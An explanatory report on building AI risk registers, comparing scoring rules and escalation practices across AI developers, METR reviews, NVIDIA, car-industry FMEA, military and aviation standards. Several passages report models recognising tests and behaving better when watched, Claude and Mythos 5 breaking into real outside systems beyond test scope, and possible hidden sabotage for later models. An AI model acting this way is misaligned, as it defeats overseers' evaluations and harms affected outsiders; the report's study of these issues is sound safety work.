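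Anthropic's February rating for novel chemical and biological weapons gave both the risk level and the uncertainty in one label: "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Its August report also discusses doubts in separate sections on whether models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and whether they recognise tests more often. Axios quotes a passage about Model 2 in which Anthropic is "less confident in this assessment" than before because its most concrete tests no longer show improvements in capability.

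The best solution is to record the estimate, the evidence grade and the level used for decisions in separate fields. If doubt raises the level, the entry should give the reason. A reader of the August rating could then have seen "very low" for the eight pathways, "low" for deliberate engineering, and an overall level of "low" with a note on the weaker evidence.

### A right answer with weak support

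Outside reviewers can agree with a rating but reject the case for it, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did with another of Anthropic's February ratings. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the risk that AI models automate research and speed up technical progress beyond what society can handle. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe "very low". Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most tests of its ability to work alone, so the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

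METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when one person is 6% of the sample. The wider argument covered full automation but not the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

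METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence for that rating inadequate. It would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only that evidence. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

METR's review of the August misalignment rating followed on 20 October. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk was low. The review was fairly light. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed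 none of its conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the developer's document can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but needs more access to check whether that evidence is accurate or complete.

METR again made two separate judgements in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

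A register needs separate fields for whether the reviewer agrees with the level and whether the reviewer finds the evidence adequate. If it recorded only agreement, METR's February review would look like approval, and the company could use the same kind of survey for its next model. If that model were more dangerous, the survey might give the same reassuring answer, and outside evidence might not arrive in time to correct it.

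### When a quiet record is evidence

Part of METR's outside evidence was that nobody had reported a certain event. A lack of reported incidents is good evidence if a dangerous system would probably have caused one by now and somebody would probably have noticed.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the company's tests. If a dangerous model would fail them nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the estimate to 2.4%. If it would fail only one time in ten, a pass lowers the estimate only to 18.4%.

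The length of the record matters too. If the chance of a theft were 26% a year, a company would still go ten years without one about one time in twenty. By the same standard, ruling out a chance above 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a theft. Pooling the records of similar companies helps, but no industry that is only a few years old can reach that total from incident records alone.

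METR also reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. METR (2026) would have been less confident in its conclusions if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against sudden, visible harm, but much weaker evidence against a hidden weakness that the model leaves in software for a later model to exploit, because such a weakness would cause no trouble for months.

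A record can also show few incidents because people haven't searched it properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three break-ins to real outside systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January, but it was still unknown when METR reviewed the sabotage report in February and March. METR's point about public use still stood because the break-in happened in a test, but the known record showed fewer incidents than had occurred.

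Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as bad or worse. This gives much better evidence than the original search did, partly because finding the known incidents is a check on the method. But four incidents is a small sample, and a search that misses almost half of all incidents would still have more than a one-in-twenty chance of finding all four.

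### Models that recognise tests

A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model may have detected the test. A dangerous model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass as often as a safe one, and repeating the test won't distinguish them. METR's (2026) main disagreement with the sabotage report was that awareness of tests might weaken Anthropic's assessment of whether the model was misaligned. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argued in August that such awareness only partly undermines the assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it could do so a great deal, especially if the model is dangerous.

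Possible awareness of being evaluated has already made one set of test results hard to interpret. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. A risk register should lower the likelihood estimate if training explains the improvement, but keep the estimate and lower the evidence grade if awareness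 explains it.

A model can also look worse when it believes it is being tested. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes this may attack a system it would otherwise leave alone, so bad behaviour in a test can overstate the risk in ordinary use, although the systems in these cases were real. Whether the result is good or bad, the register should record whether the testers checked what the model believed about its situation, and whether its behaviour changed when the test became more realistic.

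### Reserving the lowest class for strong evidence

Evidence grades matter little unless they affect decisions. One possible rule is that only entries with a high evidence grade can go in the lowest likelihood class. Any other entry starts in class 2, however low its estimate.

The second invented company's biological attack entry scored 5, because its 0.1% likelihood put it in class 1. If that 0.1% is an educated guess, the rule moves the entry to class 2. Its score becomes 10, and its owner has to write an action plan instead of only monitoring the risk.

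An estimate for a rare catastrophe can receive a high grade without 3,000 years of observation, because a long record isn't the only kind of strong evidence. Aircraft engineers can measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the chance that several fail together. Physicists had the record of cosmic rays when they assessed the risk from colliders. AI developers don't have evidence this good yet, so most of their catastrophic entries would stay out of the lowest class for now, which seems right when developers can't show that the entries belong there.

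The rule also lets confidence change the level, the same practice that made Anthropic's label hard to read. The company can reduce this problem by keeping the 0.1% estimate in the register and noting that weak evidence raised the class.

A more serious objection is that the rule favours speculation. Anyone can describe a far-fetched catastrophe with almost no evidence for or against it, and the rule would give it a score of 10. Twenty such entries would all rank above the second company's stolen-weights entry, which scores 8 and has an expected loss of $100 million a year. The company could require a detailed scenario before it accepts an entry, and limit the first action plan for a raised entry to a search for better evidence. Even so, this work would take time away from risks that are better understood.

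Owners would also have a reason to exaggerate the quality of their evidence, so someone else should grade it. An owner who lowers a likelihood estimate from 0.4% to 0.04% would get no credit until a test confirmed the reduction. This rewards owners for testing their controls rather than just describing them, though it may seem unfair to careful owners.

The rule would not change the first company's stolen-weights entry, because 0.8% is already in class 2 on that company's scale. A weakly supported estimate can be too low in any class, so a minimum for the lowest class cannot replace using the mean.

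## Combining several ratings into one ranking

A register that rates irreversibility and evidence as well as likelihood and severity needs a rule for combining the ratings into one ranking. The choice of rule can affect the ranking more than the ratings do. Multiplying the new ratings into the old score, which is the obvious method, doesn't reliably bring catastrophic entries to the top.

The second invented company's four entries show this. The company rates irreversibility on the four-level scale and evidence from 1 (strong) to 3 (weak). It gives stolen weights a 3 for irreversibility because it expects most of the damage to be deaths.

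| Entry | Likelihood | Severity | Irreversibility | Weakness of evidence | Multiplied | Added | Worst rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong answers to customers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| B. Data leak through an agent | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 48 | 11 | 4 |
| C. Stolen weights | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 48 | 11 | 4 |
| D. Decisive help with a biological attack | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 | 12 | 5 |

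### Four ways to combine the ratings

Multiplying all four ratings raises D's score from 5 to 45, above A's, which stays at 15. But D still ranks below B, whose expected loss is a hundredth of D's. The two new ratings multiply D's score by nine and B's by only four, which isn't enough to offset the difference in likelihood class.

Multiplication also makes the same step count for more at the bottom of a scale than at the top. Raising a rating from 1 to 2 doubles the score, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds a quarter. If better evidence confirmed the company's estimates for D and lowered D's evidence rating from 3 to 2, D's score would fall from 45 to 30, even though the attack would be as likely and as deadly as before.

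Adding the ratings puts D first, but only by one point. Addition counts every step on every scale equally, which is just as arbitrary. A step from strong to moderate evidence counts as much as a step from the fourth severity class to the fifth. If the company gave likelihood 1.5 times the weight, B would lead with 13, and A and D would tie at 12.5.

A sum is easier to defend if each step has an agreed size, as on the tenfold scales described earlier. If the company adds irreversibility to the likelihood and severity classes on those scales, each level of irreversibility counts as much as a tenfold increase in expected loss. A permanent harm at level 3 would then count 100 times as much as a fully reversible harm with the same expected loss. The company may want to give permanent harm extra weight, but it should choose that weight deliberately.

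Ranking each entry by its worst rating prevents a good rating on one scale from hiding a very bad one on another. Here it puts A level with D, because A happens nearly every year. In a long register, many entries would have at least one bad rating and end up close together at the top. The scales also differ in length, so a 3 is the worst rating for evidence but only the middle rating for severity.

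Listing the ratings side by side shows where the disagreement comes from. By likelihood, the order is A, B, C, D. Each of the other three scales gives the reverse order, apart from any ties. The ranking therefore depends on how much likelihood should count against everything else, which can't be determined from the ratings. The disadvantage of a side-by-side list is that managers have to weigh every entry by hand. With 100 entries they will probably do it inconsistently, and they can find a reason to put almost any entry first.

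### NVIDIA's hazard formula

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also develops models, has published a formula that combines five ratings. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe it in a document that applies from August 2025. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time, but the company wanted a method that could also cover them. The formula is:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

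| Rating | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | High probability 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual or cumulative 0.5 |
| Detectability | Latent fault 2, hard to detect 1, easy to detect 0.5 |
| Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localised 0.5 |

Scores range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4). A hazard with a very low probability that is permanent, instantaneous, latent and random scores 16 (1 × 4 × 4). A high-probability hazard rated 1 on the other four scales (intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and uniform) also scores 16 (4 × 2 × 2).

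NVIDIA calls the sum of duration and speed of onset "severity", but neither measures the size of the harm. A permanent injury gets the same rating whether it affects one person or a million. The highest score a very unlikely entry like D can get is 16. If the second company's staff rated A as frequent, transient, instantaneous, hard to detect and random, A would score 4 × 2.5 × 3 = 30, almost twice D's maximum.

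Adding duration to speed can also rank a permanent harm below an intermittent one. A permanent harm that arrives gradually gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, while an intermittent harm that arrives instantly gets 1 + 2 = 3. If their other ratings were equal, a gradual, permanent loss of human control would rank below a sudden, intermittent fault.

The document's example doesn't fit the formula. It gives a disinformation hazard an initial score of 49, but the only possible scores above 40 are 48 and 64. The residual score of 5 is possible, but if 49 is a mistake for 48, the example's three controls could reach it only by moving the hazard from the highest likelihood class to the lowest and also improving its ratings for speed of onset and detectability. The example is a template, so the figures may be placeholders, but a reader who tries to learn the method from it can't reproduce them.

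Simkin and colleagues point out that the exact score for a single risk gives little insight, and that relative levels across models and types of risk are far more useful. The score leaves out the size of the harm, and this omission matters most in such comparisons. NVIDIA considers potential harm in a preliminary step, when it sorts models into five categories by intended use, capabilities and autonomy to decide how much oversight they need. But all of a model's hazards share its category, so the category can't help rank them against each other.

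One useful feature of the method is that engineers record which rating each control is supposed to change, so a reviewer can test each effect separately. In the disinformation example, blocking toxic prompts reduces likelihood, limiting request rates slows the onset, and an invisible watermark makes the output easier to detect. NVIDIA could add a rating for the size of the harm, but on a scale from 1 to 4, a trillion-dollar loss would count only four times as much as a trivial one.

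### How the car industry replaced its risk score

Car makers and their suppliers have multiplied ratings for decades in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways a part or production step could fail, then rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. A detection rating of 10 means that existing checks would probably miss the failure. The engineers multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

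In June 2019, the American and German industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced this number with a table of "action priorities" (AIAG, 2019). VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a white paper from the German association's quality centre, explains one reason for the change. Suppliers to both European and North American manufacturers had to use two different sets of rating tables, which caused confusion.

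The other motive was the arithmetic of the risk priority number. Gray (2019) objects in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, a slide presentation for AIAG, that the number weights all three ratings equally and can't distinguish between the many combinations with the same product. The new table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and covers all 1,000 combinations. SAE, an engineering standards body, had already played down thresholds for the risk priority number in its 2009 standard.

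The full table appears in Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from a software company. These five combinations show how far it departs from multiplication:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 54 | High |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 210 | Low |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Low |

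The first two rows are an example from *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). The first is a life-threatening failure with excellent checks, and the second is a flaw that customers would hardly notice but nobody would catch. Multiplying the ratings gives both the same score. Under the Action Priority table, the team must either act on the first or write down why existing controls are enough, while action on the second is optional.

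Barsalou also compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. A threshold of 100 for the risk priority number would have required action on 5,141 of them. The table rated 3,199 as high priority, including 249 that the old threshold would have missed. The threshold would also have required action on 625 combinations that the table rates as low. If a company acts on medium priorities too, the total amount of work is about the same under both methods. The simulation made every rating equally common, so it compares the two rules but doesn't represent the failures that real factories face, and it can't show whether the new table prevents more accidents.

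The last row of the table matters most for catastrophic risks. It gives low priority to every failure with an occurrence rating of 1, even one that could kill people and that no check would detect. The old number would have been 100 in that case, just enough to trigger action. The low priority makes sense in a car factory, where an occurrence rating of 1 can mean that prevention has made the cause practically impossible. But in the invented company's register, class 1 means any chance below 0.5% a year. A developer that copied the car industry's table and kept this definition of class 1 would put D at the bottom again.

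The approach is still worth copying, because a table lets people choose the priority of each combination directly instead of accepting a formula's result. The invented company's four scales have 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 300 combinations. The car industry reduced the number it had to consider by grouping the ratings into five bands each for severity and occurrence and four for detection. Once the table is complete, the company should check that a worse rating never lowers the priority. It will also have to defend its choices, since a table can contain bad judgements just as a formula can.

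SAE's 2021 standard still allows either method, according to Barsalou. Barsalou also stresses that an action priority shows how urgently the team should act, not how large the risk is.

### Bands and a report card for AI

A lookup table can also rank rare catastrophes sensibly without any extra ratings, if its bands are wide enough. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, build one for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from nuclear power and aerospace that breaks an accident into a chain of events and estimates the chance of each. Their version asks assessors to place every scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six severity bands. A table then converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is part of it:

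| Likelihood | 1+ deaths or $10 million+ | 20+ deaths or $200 million+ | 40,000+ deaths or $40 billion+ | 500 million+ deaths or $400 trillion+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The $40 billion is probably a misprint for $400 billion, because most of the other bands value a death at $10 million.

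On this table, A falls below the lowest severity band, B gets 4, C gets 5 and D gets 6, which matches the order of their expected losses. D's 0.1% likelihood lies exactly on the border between two bands, and in the lower one D would get 5 and tie with C. The table has the long severity scale that the company's matrix lacks, and its scores are not products of band numbers. Even a less than one-in-ten-million chance of killing 500 million people gets a 6, which is higher than the score for a near-certain accident that kills one person.

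Wisakanto and colleagues use bands to avoid false precision. Assessors must also record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. These records don't affect the risk level, so weak evidence can't change the ranking, but readers can still find it in the records.

The results go into a report card, which shows the highest risk level for each aspect of the AI system, such as its reasoning, and for the system as a whole. Using the highest level keeps mild scenarios from lowering the rating of a severe one. Because all the scenarios are rated on one scale, this also avoids the main problem with taking the worst rating in the invented register, which was comparing a likelihood with a severity.

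A maximum also ignores how many scenarios reach the top level, so a system with one scenario at level 7 gets the same headline rating as a system with 20. The framework addresses this with a second output, a matrix that counts the scenarios in each cell. A more thorough team is also more likely to find a bad scenario, so careful assessors may make their system look more dangerous than careless ones would. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the framework uses the highest estimate, which guards against complacency but makes the result a cautious figure rather than a best guess.

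The maximum also depends on how finely people divide the risk. If the company split D into ten attack scenarios with a 0.01% chance each, each scenario would get a 5, and the highest level would fall from 6 to 5 without any change in the danger. Koessler and Schuett warn about the same problem in risk matrices and advise companies to describe all their risks at a similar level of detail.

When the framework was published, its tool was a spreadsheet in initial user testing. Experts had reviewed the method, but nobody had shown that it leads to better decisions.

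### Giving severity more weight

Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies could give severity more weight than likelihood, because likelihood estimates for AI catastrophes are so uncertain. They propose a new top severity class, "global", above "catastrophic". A global risk might get the highest priority even if it is only in the third-highest likelihood class. A risk in the third-highest severity class would get only the second-highest priority, even in the top likelihood class. By contrast, an example matrix in the international standard on risk assessment techniques gives likelihood more weight than severity.

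This suggestion is about the priorities in the cells of a matrix, and it works less well as a formula. If the second company multiplies likelihood by the square of severity, A scores 45, B 36, C 32 and D 25, so D is still last. With whole-number powers, D comes first only if severity is raised to the fourth power or higher. Few managers would accept such a score, though they might readily agree that a possible attack with 100,000 deaths should come before wrong answers to customers. Setting each cell's priority by hand is simpler, but the company then has to decide what priority to give the cell with the highest severity and the lowest likelihood, which is not settled in Koessler and Schuett's example.

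When likelihood is too uncertain to use, they also suggest a more radical option, replacing it with vulnerability, a rating of how exposed the company is to the threat. The rating depends mainly on whether controls exist and work, but it can also take into account the speed of onset and whether the threat is deliberate. A company can test its own controls more easily than it can estimate how many terrorists will try to misuse its model. But vulnerability leaves out how likely anyone is to attempt an attack. A company with equally weak defences against two attacks would rank them equally, even if criminals were already planning one and nobody wanted to carry out the other.

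### Counting the same thing twice

D came first when the company added all four ratings. If it adds only likelihood and severity, the totals are 8 for A, 7 for B, and 6 for both C and D. D therefore led only because of its ratings for irreversibility and weak evidence, which may already be part of the other two ratings.

Most of D's $1 trillion cost comes from deaths, and the staff put a high price on a death because nobody can reverse it. Adding a separate 3 for irreversibility counts that permanence twice. If the 0.1% is already a mean, adding points for weak evidence also counts uncertainty twice. The sum may have put D in the right place only because the double counting offset the poorly chosen class numbers. In another register, both errors could push a risk's rank in the same direction.

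Speed of onset can also be counted twice. Residual risk already depends on whether the controls act in time, so a fast harm should have a higher residual likelihood or severity. Copying the car industry's detection rating would carry the same risk, because a developer that had already lowered its likelihood estimate to reflect good monitoring would credit that monitoring twice.

The staff can check for this by asking whether an estimate would change if the rating changed. If they would lower D's severity after learning that a treatment could fully reverse the harm, severity already includes irreversibility. If they wouldn't, perhaps because the dollar figure covers only direct costs and not lasting damage to society, a separate irreversibility rating adds information.

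A rating that doesn't affect the ranking can still help the company choose a response. If a harm is irreversible, preventing it before release is more useful than planning for recovery. A fast harm needs automatic controls, because a quarterly review would come too late. If the evidence is weak, the company needs to run a test. Averaging or adding the ratings hides these differences, and two entries with the same score may need completely different action plans.

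### False precision and the case for a single number

The three entries, with multiplied scores of 48, 48 and 45, are effectively tied. The staff could easily be wrong by one class in any single rating, and that would move any of these scores by at least 9 points, more than the 3-point gap between them. NVIDIA's 64-point scale is also less precise than it looks, because its top quarter contains only one possible score, the maximum.

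A single number still has advantages. A board that has an hour to discuss risk can't weigh four ratings for each of 100 entries. A fixed rule treats entries consistently, and a manager can't easily change its weights to protect a favourite project. Auditors can also recalculate a score, which they can't do with a general impression.

A published total does less harm if the scores behind it are published too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave each an overall percentage, ranging from 8% to 34%, that is easy to report and compare. The paper also published all 780 individual scores with the reasons for them, so anyone who disagrees with the weights can calculate a different total.

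The most useful single number for a register has a unit, such as expected deaths or dollars per year. People can debate whether D's expected loss is $1 billion a year, which they can't do with a score of 45 points because it has no clear meaning. When the estimates are too rough for that, wide bands with a lookup table are the next best option. Either method only ranks the entries, so the company still needs to set a limit on acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues found that every developer scored below 25% for how it defines its risk tolerance.

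The company can recalculate the ranking under one or two rules besides the one it chooses. An entry that stays near the top under all of them is a safe priority. But D ranks first by expected loss and by addition, joint first by worst rating, and third by multiplication. When an entry's position depends this much on the rule, a named person should decide its priority and record the reason in the register.

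## Escalation rules that look at severity first

A company can avoid some of the problems with scores by escalating its most severe entries before anyone considers how likely they are. Under a severity-first rule, if an entry's worst credible outcome is bad enough, a more senior or more independent person must decide what to do about it, even if the owner thinks that outcome will almost certainly never happen. The rule determines only who decides, so that person can still consider likelihood and may accept the risk.

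The argument for such a rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms are so large that nobody could undo them or compensate the victims.
2. The likelihoods of these harms are the least reliable figures in the register.
3. A review costs very little compared with the harm.
4. Therefore, severity alone should be enough to send an entry upward.

### How well the argument holds up

The second invented company is worth $50 billion, so it couldn't pay for the damage from a $1 trillion biological attack, even if money could make up for 100,000 deaths. But many severity scales put much smaller harms in the top class. The first company's top class starts at $1 billion in damage, which a large developer and its insurers might be able to pay. A single death is also beyond compensation, yet no board can review every risk that might kill one person. So the argument works best for harms that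 are both very large and irreversible.

The $1 trillion cost of the biological attack (entry D) is a guess, and so is its 0.1% likelihood, but a severity-first rule depends only on the severity class. The company's top class starts at $10 billion, so D would stay in it even if the staff had overestimated the cost a hundredfold. If they had underestimated the likelihood fivefold, D would belong in a higher likelihood class. For stolen weights (entry C), severity is the less stable rating. C's $5 billion cost is half the minimum for the top severity class, while its 2% likelihood is four times the limit of the bottom likelihood class.

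An unreliable likelihood estimate can still be informative. The staff may be unable to tell whether the chance of the biological attack is 0.1% or 1%, but they know that either is far higher than the chance of an asteroid hitting the company's data centre this year. A rule that ignored likelihood completely would treat both risks alike.

A review costs much more if it delays a release. Suppose a review takes $50,000 in staff time and has a 1% chance of preventing an attack that would otherwise happen that year. For D, the review is worth the money if the yearly likelihood of an attack is above one in 200,000, and the staff's estimate is 200 times that. For C, the likelihood has to be above 0.1%, and the staff's estimate is 20 times that. The company can therefore justify both reviews without knowing either likelihood precisely. But if D's review also delayed a release by a month, at a cost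 of $20 million, the likelihood would have to be above about 0.2%, twice the staff's estimate. Automatic reviews are much easier to justify than automatic pauses, so reviews should start well before the release date.

The argument also assumes that the person who receives the entry will make a better decision than its owner. A board member may know much less than the owner about biology or computer security, but escalation helps because they have less to lose from a delay, can spend more money, and can compare the risk with others across the company. If the new decision-maker has the same incentives as the owner, escalation loses most of its advantage.

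### The US military standard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, covers the military's weapons, equipment and infrastructure. It has four severity categories. An accident is "catastrophic" if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Reversible significant environmental damage is one category lower, so the severity scale already partly accounts for irreversibility.

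The department must formally accept a risk before exposing people, equipment or the environment to it. A matrix of severity and likelihood gives the risk level, and a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.02, specified who could accept each level.

| Likelihood of a catastrophic accident | Risk level | Who could accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | The head of acquisition for a service, such as the Army |
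| Remote | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Improbable | Medium | The manager of the programme itself |

For high and serious risks, a representative of the people exposed to the danger must also agree. The representative comes from the command or agency responsible for those people and has about the same rank as the official accepting the risk. AI developers have no obvious equivalent, because most people at risk from a biological attack have no connection to the company. An outside evaluator or a government agency could fill part of this role.

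Likelihood therefore still determines how far up a catastrophic risk is escalated. The programme manager, who has a budget and a schedule to meet, can accept an improbable one. But the standard generally reserves "improbable" for chances below one in a million, whereas the second company's lowest likelihood class includes anything below 0.5% a year. The military measures likelihood over the life of an item instead of a year, but D's 0.1% a year would still be much too high for "improbable", so someone above the programme manager would have to accept the risk.

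A catastrophic risk also can't be rated below "medium" unless the hazard is eliminated. The Department of Defense specifies that no amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can put a hazard in the "eliminated" class.

The standard uses a different method for software because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to find and can't be taken from past data. Engineers instead combine severity with how much control the software has. If software could cause a catastrophe and nothing else could detect the problem and step in safely, the team must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. Software that only informs an operator's decisions needs less analysis. If the team skips required work, it must record the gap as a contribution to risk, and an official must accept that risk.

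This method suits AI agents, because a company can more easily check whether an agent needs permission to act than estimate the chance of a disaster. It suits misuse less well. In D, the model only gives an attacker information, so the military categories would probably count it as having little control, even though its advice could contribute to 100,000 deaths.

### Aircraft certification

Aviation regulators combine a limit on likelihood with a rule that applies regardless of likelihood. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe. It accompanies rule changes that the Federal Register (2024) published on 27 August.

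Engineers first classify each possible failure by its effects. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The manufacturer must then show two things:

- The catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. In numbers, this is about one in a billion per flight hour or less.
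- No single failure can cause it. Engineers must assume that any one part could fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability".

The ban on single failures dates from early aircraft, which had to satisfy a "single fault" criterion. The FAA added numerical probabilities in 1982, when systems had become too complex to assess by that criterion alone. It still treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement. A calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the methods are too uncertain.

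An aircraft with two pumps shows why both requirements are useful. Suppose each pump has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of a crash in any hour is one in 10 billion, which meets the numerical limit. But if both pumps depend on the same power cable, a broken cable stops both, and that figure is wrong. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

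By this definition, the setting that turned off both the filters and the logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a single failure. A developer could apply the same test to weight theft, without estimating any likelihood, by checking whether one administrator, one stolen login or one wrong setting could defeat the security keys, the data caps and the two-person approval together.

The single-failure test is harder to meet when someone is trying to cause the harm. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. An attacker who gets past one control will look for a way past the next, so the controls don't fail independently, as unrelated pumps do. Developers can still use the test against attackers, but they shouldn't multiply the failure rates of their controls to estimate the chance that all of them fail.

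Severity also determines how much work the manufacturer has to do. A review of the design and installation may be enough for a minor failure, while a catastrophic one usually requires detailed analysis. The FAA doesn't always ask for a probability. For certain escape equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead, because evacuations can happen in so many ways that nobody can calculate the chance of the equipment failing when passengers need it.

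### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are the closest equivalent to these rules in AI developers' published frameworks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes and describes scenarios that could lead to each one. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skills becomes able to carry out complex chemical or biological work. Before adding safeguards, Meta tests whether a model could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios.

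A model reaches the "high" threshold if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, and Meta will then release it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate". The "critical" threshold applies if further development alone could do the same. It can also apply if releasing the model would create new catastrophic risks that Meta can't mitigate and whose likelihood or severity it can't adequately estimate. Someone using a risk matrix would have to guess a likelihood for such a risk, and a low guess would lower its priority. Under Meta's rule, the lack of a good estimate is a reason for more caution.

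These thresholds don't require anyone to estimate the chance of an attack, although capability is a rough proxy for part of it. Likelihood matters later, because Meta continues developing a critical model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The framework gives no figure for those levels.

Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the threshold, and either of them can approve a release. Both are senior enough to stop a release, but the director works under the Chief AI Officer, so the process is less independent than a review by people outside the AI organisation would be.

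### Tiers and safety margins in the European code

The European Commission's code requires a similar approach. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the company has planned for the next step. Companies can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks that always count as systemic, which include cyberattacks and loss of control.

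Companies must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they apply the tiers. The margin has to account for the chance that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that people will get around the safeguards or switch them off. Suppose a company sets a tier at 60% on a test of hacking skill, and users of its earlier models have scored up to 8 points higher than its own testers did. With an 8-point margin, the company would treat a model that scores 52% as having reached the tier.

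The code sets no minimum size for the margin, so a company could choose one point. It would have to describe and justify its choice in the report it sends to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must still take their probability estimates into account when they decide whether the risk is acceptable, and under Measure 4.2 they can proceed only if it is.

### NVIDIA's approval levels

Before anyone scores a model's hazards, NVIDIA decides who must approve the model. The level of oversight depends on the model's category, which Simkin and colleagues set by the highest of its ratings for intended use, capabilities and autonomy.

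| Category | Example | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| MR5 | A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities | An independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, approves the detailed risk assessment |
| MR4 | A model for defence and security | The head of the business unit approves it |
| MR3 | A model for healthcare or transport | Engineers record risk controls and test results, with periodic reviews |
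| MR1 and MR2 | A model for retail or education | Engineers record test results |

Typical safeguards can't lower a model's category. A vision system for a self-driving car stays in MR3 even if it is perfectly accurate and has backups, so a team can't avoid oversight by claiming that its controls work well. But a team can lower the category by restricting what the model can be used for. For example, it could move a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and then technically preventing its use outside them. This distinction makes sense because the restriction removes some of the ways the model could cause harm, whereas an ordinary control only makes them less likely.

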